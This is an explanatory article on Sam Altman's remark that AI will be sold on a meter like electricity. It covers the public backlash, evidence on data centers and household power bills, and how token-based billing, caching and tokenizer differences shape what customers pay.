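# Sam Altman's claim that AI will be sold on a meter, like electricity or water

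## What Altman said at the BlackRock summit

Metered AI is artificial intelligence sold by the amount used, as electricity is sold by the kilowatt-hour. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described it as the future of the industry at an infrastructure conference in Washington, DC, on Wednesday 11 March 2026. He said that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter". BlackRock, one of the world's largest investment managers, hosted the conference. Altman's interviewer on stage, Adebayo Ogunlesi, heads BlackRock's infrastructure business, Global Infrastructure Partners, and has sat on OpenAI's board since January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

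Altman's line about the meter took a few seconds of a conversation that lasted more than half an hour. It was part of a longer argument that the industry should build until there is plenty of AI for everyone. He reasoned that AI companies sell a product that runs on computing power, that customers want more of it than the companies can supply, and that a lasting shortage would leave AI to the rich.

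### The audience

BlackRock manages about $14 trillion. A month before the event, *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure 'bottlenecks'* (Witkowski, 2026) reported that the firm saw the money and labor that data centers require as one of the country's "most stubborn bottlenecks". BlackRock held the invitation-only summit to bring together the people who could remove that bottleneck. The firm's account of the day, *2026 Infrastructure Summit*, put the investment that American infrastructure needs at roughly $10 trillion. It quoted a governor, several senators, the transportation secretary, the heads of Chevron and the power company NextEra, and the president of a federation of construction unions.

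The union leaders had a particular reason to listen to Altman, because on the same day the federation North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU, 2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explained in Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) that the company would need 20% more tradespeople than exist today to reach 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. OpenAI's contribution to the training was a modest $1.5 million over five years.

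Altman was speaking to people who finance, permit and build large physical projects, and his argument for building more suited them. When BlackRock later chose a line of Altman's to publish, it picked one about how expensive infrastructure is and how far ahead a company has to commit to it, rather than the one about the meter.

### Tokens, compute and metering

A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT handles text in small chunks called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and models that work with images or sound turn those into tokens too. The model reads a request as a string of tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. Every token takes some work by the company's chips. The industry calls the chips' processing power "compute". Because so many chips need a great deal of electricity, companies often state their compute as the power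 their data centers draw, in gigawatts.

Under metered pricing, the customer's bill is the price of a token times the number of tokens. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, a request that takes 5,000 tokens costs one cent. The usual alternative is a flat fee, such as a monthly subscription, that doesn't change with use. OpenAI charges both ways. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), listed subscriptions for consumers and teams, a free tier with advertising, and usage-based charges for businesses that build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore already sells part of its AI the way Altman described, and his claim is a forecast about the rest.

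Altman explained two more terms, training and inference, about thirteen minutes into the recording transcribed by Rev as *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. In training, a huge number of chips work through a body of data for weeks or months, and the product is "just a file of numbers". Altman compared this to the 22 years that a person may spend growing up and getting an education. Inference happens afterwards, whenever someone puts a question to the model and gets a response. He compared it to the one second that an educated adult needs for a physics problem. A customer's meter counts inference. The company pays for training beforehand and has to recover that cost from the price of tokens or from other income.

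### The passage in order

OpenAI had recently raised $110 billion, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners, and Ogunlesi said somebody had asked him, "what are we spending all that money on?" Altman answered that it was going to infrastructure. He conceded that OpenAI does things that "look weird" from outside, such as spending heavily before the revenue arrives and selling advertising, and attributed them to a "fundamental belief in abundance of intelligence". A little over four minutes into the recording, he said the goal was to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He credited the slogan to the energy business and admitted that it "didn't quite work" there.

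Altman then said that OpenAI wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" and to stop "always being capacity constrained". He said the company would remain constrained unless it changed what it was doing. Ogunlesi asked whether capacity meant compute, and Altman said yes.

Ogunlesi next asked Altman to explain his saying that "compute is revenues". Friar had written publicly in January that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in each of the three years. Friar inferred that more compute would have brought in customers and money sooner.

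The match is striking, but three yearly totals cannot show whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. Revenue also pays for compute, as Friar says in describing a self-reinforcing cycle, so fast-growing sales would produce the same pattern. Friar also acknowledged that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's "always".

Altman said that OpenAI's business, and he thought that of every other model provider, was going to "look like selling tokens". He then described why some tokens would cost more than others. They might come from a bigger or a smaller model. The model might do more or less reasoning, which means producing extra tokens while it works toward an answer. It might run all the time in the background, or only on request for customers who want to pay less. It might also work extremely hard on one valuable problem, at a cost of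 tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and someday billions. In his next sentence Altman made the comparison with electricity, although kilowatt-hours don't vary in grade this way.

At about 5:46 in Rev's timing, Altman described a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". People buy it on a meter, he said, "and use it for whatever they want to use it for". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* ended the quotation at the word "meter", as did a widely seen post on X in May, so readers who saw only the short version missed the part about customers using it however they want. The full version is closer to how people deal with a power company, which measures how much electricity they use but doesn't ask what they use it for.

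By Altman's own account, the free hand has limits. Later in the same conversation he said that the rules and limits for AI have to come from society through the democratic process, and that companies like OpenAI should have "a real voice" about where the technology is not ready or could do great harm. The phrase "from us" is also ambiguous. Altman had just been talking about every model provider, so "us" may mean OpenAI or the whole industry, and nothing else in the transcript makes clear which.

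Altman immediately added a warning about supply. He expected demand to keep climbing, and said that if supply fell short, "we either can't sell it or the price gets really high". In that case, he said, either AI "kind of goes to rich people" or society makes "central planning decisions" about which uses get the limited supply. He thought such decisions "almost always go badly". He said the best course in the whole history of capitalism was "to just flood the market". Ogunlesi agreed and moved on to Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers.

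A few minutes later, Altman said he was also "hoping for a miracle" in how much work models can do per watt, to buy time while construction continues. He said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, its latest at the time. He put the interval at 16 months, then said it might have been somewhat longer.

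OpenAI was also designing a chip only for inference, which Altman wanted to be the cheapest to run, not necessarily the fastest. In August, Friar (2026) published the first measurements in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reporting that the chip, Jalapeño, delivered more peak output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark comparison.

### The argument in steps

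Altman did not lay his reasoning out as a list, and on stage the goal came before the reasons for it. Put in logical order, the argument runs:

1. AI companies are in the business of selling tokens, and customers will pay for them by the amount used, as they pay for electricity or water.
2. Producing tokens takes compute, so a company's compute limits how much it can sell.
3. Demand is growing faster than compute, and on the present course the shortage will last.
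4. In a shortage, some customers go without, or the price rises until mainly the rich can pay, or society decides centrally who gets what.
5. All of these outcomes are bad, so the industry should build enough compute to flood the market.
6. With enough compute, intelligence becomes too cheap to meter.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Whether companies sell tokens and whether a shortage of compute limits their sales are questions of present fact. The claim that demand will keep exceeding supply is a forecast. The objection to central planning is a political judgment, and someone could accept all the earlier claims and still prefer that hospitals or schools get compute first in a shortage.

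The weakest step in the argument is the one from building data centers to making AI cheap. New data centers end a shortage only if demand does not grow to fill them, and OpenAI expects demand to grow. Friar invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes more efficient to use. That would be good for OpenAI's revenue, but it complicates the promise of abundance, because each fall in price could bring in enough new use to keep the data centers full. Selling AI on a meter is also in tension with the goal of making it "too cheap to meter", since a seller who reached that goal would have little reason to charge by use.

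Altman had made the core of this argument before the summit. In a September 2025 blog post, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the literal key* covered, he imagined that 10 gigawatts of compute might let AI find a cure for cancer, or else tutor every student on earth. With too little compute, somebody would have to choose between them, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build", he wrote. In March he described such choices as "central planning decisions" that go badly, and he added a second danger, a price that only the rich can pay.

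### The record and the date

Rev's transcript includes the whole passage but has flaws. It starts in the middle of one of Altman's answers, so its timestamps count from the start of the recording, not the conversation. It also renders the model o1 as "01" and quotes Altman as referring to a limited "impute supply". The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) printed its own version of the passage with "compute supply", which is evidently correct.

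Rev also labels the speakers only as interviewer and interviewee. The Blaze and Gizmodo both name Ogunlesi as the interviewer. The questions support this, because the interviewer refers to "we at BlackRock" and to the AI that "we are developing at OpenAI", and few people have ties to both companies.

A news report from the following day covers some of the missing opening. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, focused mostly on Altman's comments about jobs. It also reported his view that AI had crossed into "major economic utility" over the previous few months, where "utility" means usefulness, not a service like water. According to Lichtenberg, Altman predicted that the thinking capacity inside data centers could exceed all human capacity outside them by late 2028.

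Gizmodo reversed the order of Altman's statements, one of two errors that have since been made about the remark. It quoted the line about the meter first and wrote that Altman "expanded on this idea" with "too cheap to meter". He had used that slogan about a minute and a half earlier, when asked what OpenAI was spending its money on. Altman first stated an aim, then described a way of charging when Ogunlesi asked about revenue.

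The other error concerns the date. In late May, Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* referred to a "recent appearance" and embedded an X post of 25 May that carried the shortened quotation. Noqta's *Altman Pitches AI as a Metered Utility Like Electricity at BlackRock Summit* (2026), which credits Tom's Guide as its source, then dated the speech itself to 25 May. It emphasized that Pope Leo had issued an encyclical on AI and human dignity the same day, and presented the two as rival messages. Lichtenberg's report, dated 12 March, and BlackRock's own page show that Altman had spoken nearly eleven weeks before the encyclical, which coincided only with the recirculation of an old clip.

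## How the public reacted

Altman's sentence about the meter angered people online twice, first in the days after the summit and again in late May. Each time, a short clip on X set off the argument, and the quotation ended at the word "meter".

### The clip in March and in May

An X account called Chief Nerd posted the clip on 12 March, the day after Altman spoke. *Ultra tech bro Sam Altman wants to put all 'intelligence' behind a paywall*, an article on the humor site The Poke, collected fifteen hostile replies and summed up Altman's plan as taking people's things and selling them back "at a premium". On the same day, Gizmodo imagined someone "unable to pay their intelligence bill". According to RoboRhythms' *Sam Altman Compared AI to Electricity* (2026), a thread on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about advanced AI, drew 1,700 comments in 48 hours.

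People repeated the short version of Altman's remark, although the context was available almost at once. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, printed the whole sentence and put his warning about the rich directly under its headline. Lichtenberg's report in Fortune (2026) included Altman's wish to "flood the world with intelligence".

On 25 May another X post carried the same truncated sentence in capital letters. Tom's Guide built an article around it and listed the critics' questions, and a forum thread about the article received 347 points and 112 comments. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* correctly placed the speech in March and reported that it had "reignited" discussion. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, in *Sam Altman said OpenAI wants AI to work like a utility* (2026), misquoted Altman as saying "then we'll make people buy it from us on a meter". Altman did not say "make", and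 adding the word changed a forecast about customers into a threat.

### What the cut changed

The clip left out the end of Altman's sentence, his warning about scarcity, and his goal of making intelligence too cheap to meter. Someone who saw only the clip could reasonably conclude that he wanted to make thinking expensive, and The Poke's use of the word "premium" suggests that its writer did. In the full recording, Altman treats a high price as something to avoid. A few seconds after the clip ends, he raises the same concern as critics who feared that only the rich would have AI.

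The words cut from Altman's remark are a much weaker defense against people who object to the sale itself. In the full passage, he doesn't address whose writing the models were trained on or how many companies would own the meters. Gizmodo's writer quoted the slogan about cheapness and still thought it sounded closer to "you get what you pay for". The cut made the remark sound greedier than it was, but the full version would not have ended the argument.

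### The case for the comparison, and the objections

Some people thought the comparison was right. The Substack post *Sam Altman "We see a future where intelligence is a utility"* read it as a prediction that AI will always be available, that people will pay for what they use instead of buying software once, and that they will eventually stop noticing they are using it. Tom's Guide gave more room to critics but called the analogy "surprisingly logical", since most people do not generate their own electricity and many companies already rent AI from a provider. Few of the critics disputed Altman's description of the business, but they disliked the business itself.

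**Selling people their own work.** On 12 March, the X account Truthstream Media posted a mock confession in which Altman says "We stole all your knowledge and art" and will now meter it and sell it back to you. AI companies trained their models on books, articles, forum posts and art by millions of people, most of whom they never paid directly. A power company has to buy its coal or gas, but on this view writers and artists supplied the fuel for free and are now billed for the electricity. Lowering the price of tokens would not answer the complaint, because the writers would still be unpaid. The complaint has little to do with metering, though, since it would apply equally to a monthly subscription. Part of what customers pay for is also the chips and power behind each answer, which no writer supplied.

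Gizmodo's joke about an unpaid intelligence bill has a serious point. Tom's Guide distinguished electricity, which powers machines, from intelligence, which people use to learn, create and make decisions, and asked what happens once schools, workplaces and governments depend on a private company for it. If teachers set homework on the assumption that every pupil has AI, a pupil whose family can't pay for it is worse off than before AI existed. Many places limit when a power company may cut off a household, but AI customers have no comparable protection. OpenAI's free tier softens the objection for now, but the company can change its terms.

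One response was that people may not need metered AI if they can run a good model on their own computer. In a forum thread titled *Sam Altman says OpenAI wants to sell intelligence like a utility*, a user called fruitycoder compared metered AI to a world that had settled on metered electricity even though solar panels were already cheaper and easier to install. Altman weakened that reassurance in late October when he suggested that memory chips in personal devices running local AI were a poor use of a scarce resource, as Salomons (2026) recounts in *memory leaks*. Gizmodo reported that he found the situation "quite terrible", and the remark set off another round of anger. Salomons objected that the public has not yet agreed that corporate AI is a social good that deserves the chips.

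Some critics worried that a few companies would control AI, and objected to Altman's words "from us". Electricity is the same whoever generates it and doesn't influence what customers conclude, but a company that sells reasoning can shape the answers. Altman has said that he shares the concern. At the summit he said that decisions about AI do not belong to "the handful of companies that happen to be developing it". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he warned in an August podcast against a future in which most people lose their say. His agreement is not much of a safeguard, since he runs one of those companies. The strength of the objection also depends on whether the market stays concentrated.

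On 12 March, an X user called Bark wrote that OpenAI began as an open-source nonprofit for the benefit of humanity, and that Altman then raised billions, closed the code, converted it to a for-profit and scraped the internet without asking. The strongest version of this complaint is that OpenAI won people's trust by promising to share something it now sells. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit origins do not by themselves rule out charging, since nonprofit hospitals charge too. The complaint about openness is harder to answer, because people could run openly released models without paying OpenAI.

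### Does AI already raise household bills?

Some critics also objected that the AI industry raises people's bills for existing utilities, a claim that, unlike the other complaints, can be checked against data. A commenter named terranoid, under the same forum headline, complained that AI companies need "our utilities, all of them". Gizmodo blamed OpenAI and the rest of the industry for "skyrocketing energy costs across the country".

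Altman had himself raised the subject of electricity prices about 26 minutes into the recording transcribed by Rev. Listing obstacles facing American AI, he said that data centers "are getting blamed for electricity price hikes", and then that companies blame AI for layoffs "whether or not it really is about AI". He did not say whether data centers were responsible for the price increases, but pairing the two examples suggests that he thought some of the blame was misplaced.

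The best evidence on Altman's side is *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), which estimates that data centers slightly lowered average household electricity rates in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires, substations and power plants that cost about the same however much power people use. A large new customer shares those fixed costs, so everyone's rate can fall if serving that customer costs less than the existing average.

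Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so a correlation between data centers and low rates doesn't show that data centers lower rates. To test for cause, Watten and colleagues used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the highways and data centers follow the cables, but the plan should have no separate effect on today's electricity prices after accounting for population and economic output. Using this method, they found that 10% more data center capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. They calculated that data centers cut the average household's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024.

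That last figure is less certain than the general finding. When Watten and colleagues used only the years from 2019 onward, the effect was half as large, which would imply a cut closer to 3%. When they looked at year-to-year changes, they found no effect. Two of the three researchers also work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies largely fund. The evidence that data centers did not raise average household rates through 2024 is stronger than the evidence that they cut rates by a particular amount. Even in Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, rates rose about as much as in the average state.

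Watten and colleagues themselves caution that the years after 2024 may be different. Gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, and a shortage can make new power more expensive than old. *AI for AI* (2026), a study of the Texas market, also argues that the EPRI result covers a period of modest growth and spare capacity, so it reveals little about wholesale prices once supply is tight.

Supply is already tight in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey and Virginia to Illinois. Utility Dive (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor found that existing and expected data centers accounted for 9% of the wholesale price of power in the first seven months of 2026. That share was $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, close to the American average, would pay about $9 more a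 month if its supplier passed on the whole amount.

The monitor's figure covers only those availability payments and excludes any effect of data centers on the price of the electricity itself. Data centers are also not to blame for the whole recent increase. PJM's total wholesale cost per unit rose 50.3% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026). Energy costs accounted for about three-fifths of that increase, and the firm stated that data centers did not cause all of the rise in availability payments either.

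Some of the charge is for data centers that do not exist yet. Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total in PJM's December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for facilities not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If those facilities never open, customers will have paid to cover forecast demand that never occurred.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen in Texas if developers completed all 371 announced data-center projects by 2030, which would together draw 38.9 gigawatts. In the main case, household electricity from May to October would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $15 more a month if usage stayed the same. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the weather year.

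Developers often announce more than they build, so demand may never reach the full 38.9 gigawatts. But in the same model, a quarter of the announced demand still produced well over half of the cost increase that came through wholesale prices.

In March, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Particle.news' *Pew Survey Shows Rising Public Opposition to Data Centers* described as nonbinding. Gizmodo acknowledged that OpenAI and others had agreed to cover the energy costs of their projects. Microsoft had promised in January to subsidize utility rates where it builds, but The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* pointed out that no independent party checks whether it does.

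In the main Texas case, only 32% of the increase came from charges for new transmission lines. The other 68% came from higher wholesale prices, which everyone on the grid pays, so a company could pay for every line it needs and still leave its neighbors with about two-thirds of the extra cost. Adding power plants would reduce the increase more. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants beside the data centers, the household increase fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents.

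Altman's phrase "getting blamed" was a fair description of the national average up to 2024, but not of the PJM grid region in 2026. Gizmodo's claim about the whole country went further than the evidence, which supports a noticeable extra cost in some regions and further increases if supply lags behind demand. The New Republic cited a projection that household rates in Virginia could rise by as much as 25% by 2030.

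The dispute over water has been about quantity more than price. Fortune (2026) reported that at a summit in India in February, Altman called claims that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per query "completely untrue, totally insane" and said that its data centers had largely moved away from evaporative cooling. His response answers an exaggeration about single queries but does not settle whether a large data center strains a particular town's supply or raises what its residents pay.

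### How wide the backlash was

Polls are a better guide to public opinion than replies to a viral post. The people who reply are not a representative sample, and a thread with 1,700 comments may have far fewer authors. The polls described here measured opinion about AI and about data centers, but none asked about Altman's remark. Opinion about AI has changed differently from opinion about data centers.

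The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans in February and March and again from mid-June to mid-July. In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, it reported that opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The clip's second wave came between the two surveys but had no visible effect on what Americans thought of AI itself. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years fell slightly, from 42% to 39%, and 18% in the summer survey expected a positive effect.

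Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found even stronger opposition in early March, when 71% opposed a local data center, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed a nuclear plant nearby. Gallup's figure is probably higher than Annenberg's partly because the two polls offered different answer choices. A quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents chose "neither support nor oppose", while almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. A Decision Desk poll, reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*, came close to Gallup's result.

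Higher bills are part of the reason people oppose data centers, but not the largest part. When Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, with water and energy at 18% each. About a fifth mentioned economic harm, a category that included higher utility bills. In a January survey reported in Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), 38% said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, 6% said mostly good, and 21% weren't sure. Among people who had heard a lot about data centers, 67% said mostly bad.

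Americans blame power companies more than data centers for rising home energy costs. In March, three-quarters said their costs had risen in recent years, according to Pew Research Center's *In all regions, most Americans say their home energy costs have gone up*. In the same survey, 64% called utilities' desire to make more money a major reason, and 43% said the same of data centers. A POLITICO poll covered by E&E News found many Americans willing to support a local data center even if it raised their electric bill a little.

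The opposition has had effects well beyond social media. *Clearly, people hate data centers* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that local resistance had blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion, and that by July local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums. Little of this can be attributed to Altman's remark about meters. The local complaints described in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) were about utility bills, water, noise and property values. The firebomb attack on Altman's home in April is not evidence of how people reacted to the remark either, since the suspect's manifesto was about human extinction.

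By August, Altman had stopped treating the hostility as one obstacle among several. "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," he told Time. On a podcast the same month, he said the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'*, 2026). Better explanations may not be enough to win support for data centers. Annenberg found that frequent AI users were much less negative about AI's effect on the country than people who never used it, yet 60% of frequent users opposed a data center nearby, almost the same share as nonusers.

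Altman also suggested to Time that companies could build data centers where fewer people live, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it. Data centres are the new public enemy* (2026). That would spare people the noise and the view, but it would do little to keep their electric bills down. When Zhou and colleagues placed the same 5 gigawatts of demand at six sites across Texas and let the grid expand to serve it, the average wholesale price rose by nearly the same amount wherever the data centers stood. Remote sites were also harder to supply. Without new lines or power plants, the shortfall around the small town of Childress was more than 500 times as large as in Houston.

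## How AI use is measured and billed

Many businesses already receive the kind of bill that Altman's critics objected to. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charge software developers by the token and publish their prices, so anyone can work out what a given amount of use should cost. Checking the amount used is harder because the provider counts the tokens on its own computers.

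### From prompt to bill

When a company's software sends a question to one of these models, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each one with a number. The provider counts these tokens as input. A reasoning model then works through the problem in reasoning tokens, which the customer usually doesn't see in full, before producing the answer. The provider counts both as output. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, partly because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one after another.

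Providers also store text that a model has recently processed. When a later request begins with the same text, the provider counts that part as cached input and charges a small fraction of the normal price. The bill is the sum over all kinds of token:

Bill = Σ (number of tokens of a kind × price per million for that kind) ÷ 1,000,000

OpenAI gives this formula in its rate card for companies that pay for ChatGPT by the token, with input, cached input and output as the three kinds of token. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge other fees, such as $10 per thousand web searches, and bill the retrieved text as input.

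The standard prices in late 2026, in dollars per million tokens, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
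| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The Haiku prices apply to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. For longer prompts, Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole request, including the first 100,000 tokens.

### A short chat and a long agent task

A question and its instructions might come to 1,000 tokens, and the model might write 1,600 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the input would cost 0.8 cents and the output, including the reasoning, 8 cents, or 8.8 cents in total. Almost three-quarters of that is for the reasoning. The bill would be the same on Claude Fable 5.2 for the same token counts, because its input and output prices are the same.

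An agent is a model that works through a long job with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its bill builds up differently because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the software has to resend the whole history each time. For example, an agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and make 100 calls, each adding 600 tokens written by the model and 400 from the results of its actions. By the end, it would have written 60,000 tokens and read 5.95 million, of which only 109,000 were new.

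| Model | Short chat | Agent task, no caching | Agent task, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.088 | $50.00 | $5.83 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.088 | $50.00 | $4.66 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.022 | $12.50 | $1.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.001 | $0.63 | $0.10 |

Without caching, almost $47 of the $50 pays for the model to reread text. With caching, the customer pays a quarter more than the normal input price to store each new piece of text, and then very little each time the model rereads it. The saving depends on avoiding long pauses between calls, because at the cheaper storage rates, stored text expires after 30 minutes at OpenAI and after five at Anthropic. If the agent on Claude Fable 5.2 waited ten minutes for a person's approval just before its last call, storing the history again would cost about $1.09, compared with two cents to read it from storage.

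These figures depend heavily on how the agent works. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 costs only 58 cents, including 8 cents for hosting the session, but it assumes 50,000 input tokens in total, less than a hundredth of what the agent above reads. The customer's choice of software can affect the cost as much as the choice of model. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the cost of a successfully completed coding task varied 5- to 30-fold depending on the program that ran the model. The difference came from how much text the program sent at the start of every call, how many calls it made and how heavily it checked its work.

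The provider adds some of the input text that customers pay for. For example, Anthropic's tool for letting a model operate a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens of definitions and instructions to a request. Caching makes these tokens cheap when later requests repeat them.

### The price differences Altman described

The price lists support Altman's point about model size. A token from Astra costs 80 times as much as one from Luna, the smallest model on OpenAI's list.

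More reasoning effort also raises the bill because it uses more tokens. OpenAI's ChatGPT rate card lists the same token prices for every reasoning level, from "light" to "ultra", unless it notes an exception. If Astra wrote ten times as much reasoning in the short chat, the bill would rise from 8.8 cents to about 66 cents, though the answer might not be any longer.

Customers also pay for speed. Anthropic gives a 50% discount on batches of requests that can wait, and OpenAI also lists a half-price tier. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests if it has two hours to finish them and 40% off if it has eight. Both companies charge double for their fast modes. OpenAI's "Ultrafast" service costs three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. From then, the same short chat could cost between 4.4 cents and 53 cents, depending only on how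 soon the customer wants the answer. Some electricity suppliers similarly charge less for power at night.

An always-on model costs more, as Altman remarked, because it uses more tokens. OpenAI's background discount is consistent with this because it lowers the price of each token for jobs that can wait. The multimillion-dollar jobs Altman imagined would use an enormous number of tokens, since $10 million buys 250 billion output tokens at Astra's standard price.

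Altman doesn't mention caching in Rev's transcript, though it saves more money in the agent example than any discount for waiting. Caching has no real counterpart in electricity, where a household that boils the same kettle twice pays full price both times.

### Subscriptions as a hidden meter

ChatGPT subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee never see a token count, but OpenAI still has to keep usage within what the fee covers. Yotta Labs (2026), an AI vendor, reported that ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans included GPT-6 Astra at no extra charge but capped the number of messages subscribers could send it each week or month.

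A message cap measures use only roughly, because each exchange counts as one message whether it would have cost 9 cents or 66 cents at the developer price. Subscribers can't tell what a particular use costs, so they can't easily compare the plan with a competitor's. The company could also lower the cap, or have the model reason less, without changing the advertised monthly price.

A subscriber who pays a flat fee gets a predictable bill and has no reason to worry about padded token counts. But every extra token costs the provider money, so the provider is tempted to give the customer too little reasoning. With metered pricing, the provider is tempted to produce or report too many tokens because it charges for each one.

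### Why a token is not a standard unit

A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy from every supplier, but the amount of text in a token depends on the provider's tokenizer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, including essays, computer code, tables and the digits of pi. For most kinds, the number of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% between the highest and lowest tokenizers. For numbers and emojis, the gap was 100%. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is five tokens for Google's Gemini and six for GPT-5.

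Roberts and colleagues found that the number of English words per token varies too much for the common rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of a word. Tokenizers such as those of Claude and Gemini fit more than three-quarters of a word into a token when the words are common, but the average was only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token for words drawn at random from a large English dictionary. A medical report will therefore usually cost more to process than a friendly email with the same number of words.

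The same document can thus cost different amounts to process with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, even though their list prices are identical. A provider can also change the size of its unit. Anthropic says the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text, but helps the models perform better. If the price per token stays the same, reading a given document can cost up to 35% more. Customers may still spend less overall if the better model needs fewer attempts, but the price list doesn't show whether it will.

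The number of tokens also depends on the language of the text. Roberts and colleagues ran tokenizers on 11 essays translated into different languages and found that the number of characters per token differed markedly between languages. Comparing languages by tokens per character can overstate the extra cost of Chinese, because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a letter, so a translation needs fewer characters.

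The unit used to measure text can reverse a comparison of token use between languages. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found that Bangla needed fewer tokens than English per byte, the unit of computer storage, but twice as many per character. Both results are correct because a Bangla character takes up more bytes than an English one. A customer in Dhaka needs to know how many more tokens the same content takes in Bangla than in English, which neither result measures.

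### The incentive to overcount

A customer who knows the tokenizer can recount the tokens in a visible answer but can't fully verify the bill, because a model can build the same word from different tokens and only the provider sees which ones it used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge double for the same word.

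Competition might make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a lower price per token and inflate its token counts to make up the difference. It could then earn as much from each answer as an honest rival while attracting customers who compare price lists.

One proposed safeguard is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that an unusual way of splitting text into tokens would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible split is, in general, computationally very hard, but they also showed that a provider can overcharge without finding it. A simple procedure that split tokens further and reported the result only when it looked plausible overcharged users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2%. When the model had fewer tokens to choose from at each step, the figure fell to 1.8% and then 0.28%. The model was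 also running at a setting that made its word choices unusually random, so 11.2% is closer to a worst case for this method than to a typical result.

Bills can vary even when the provider is honest. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) points out that two customers can send the same prompt and receive identical answers but pay different amounts, because the model generated the text from different tokens.

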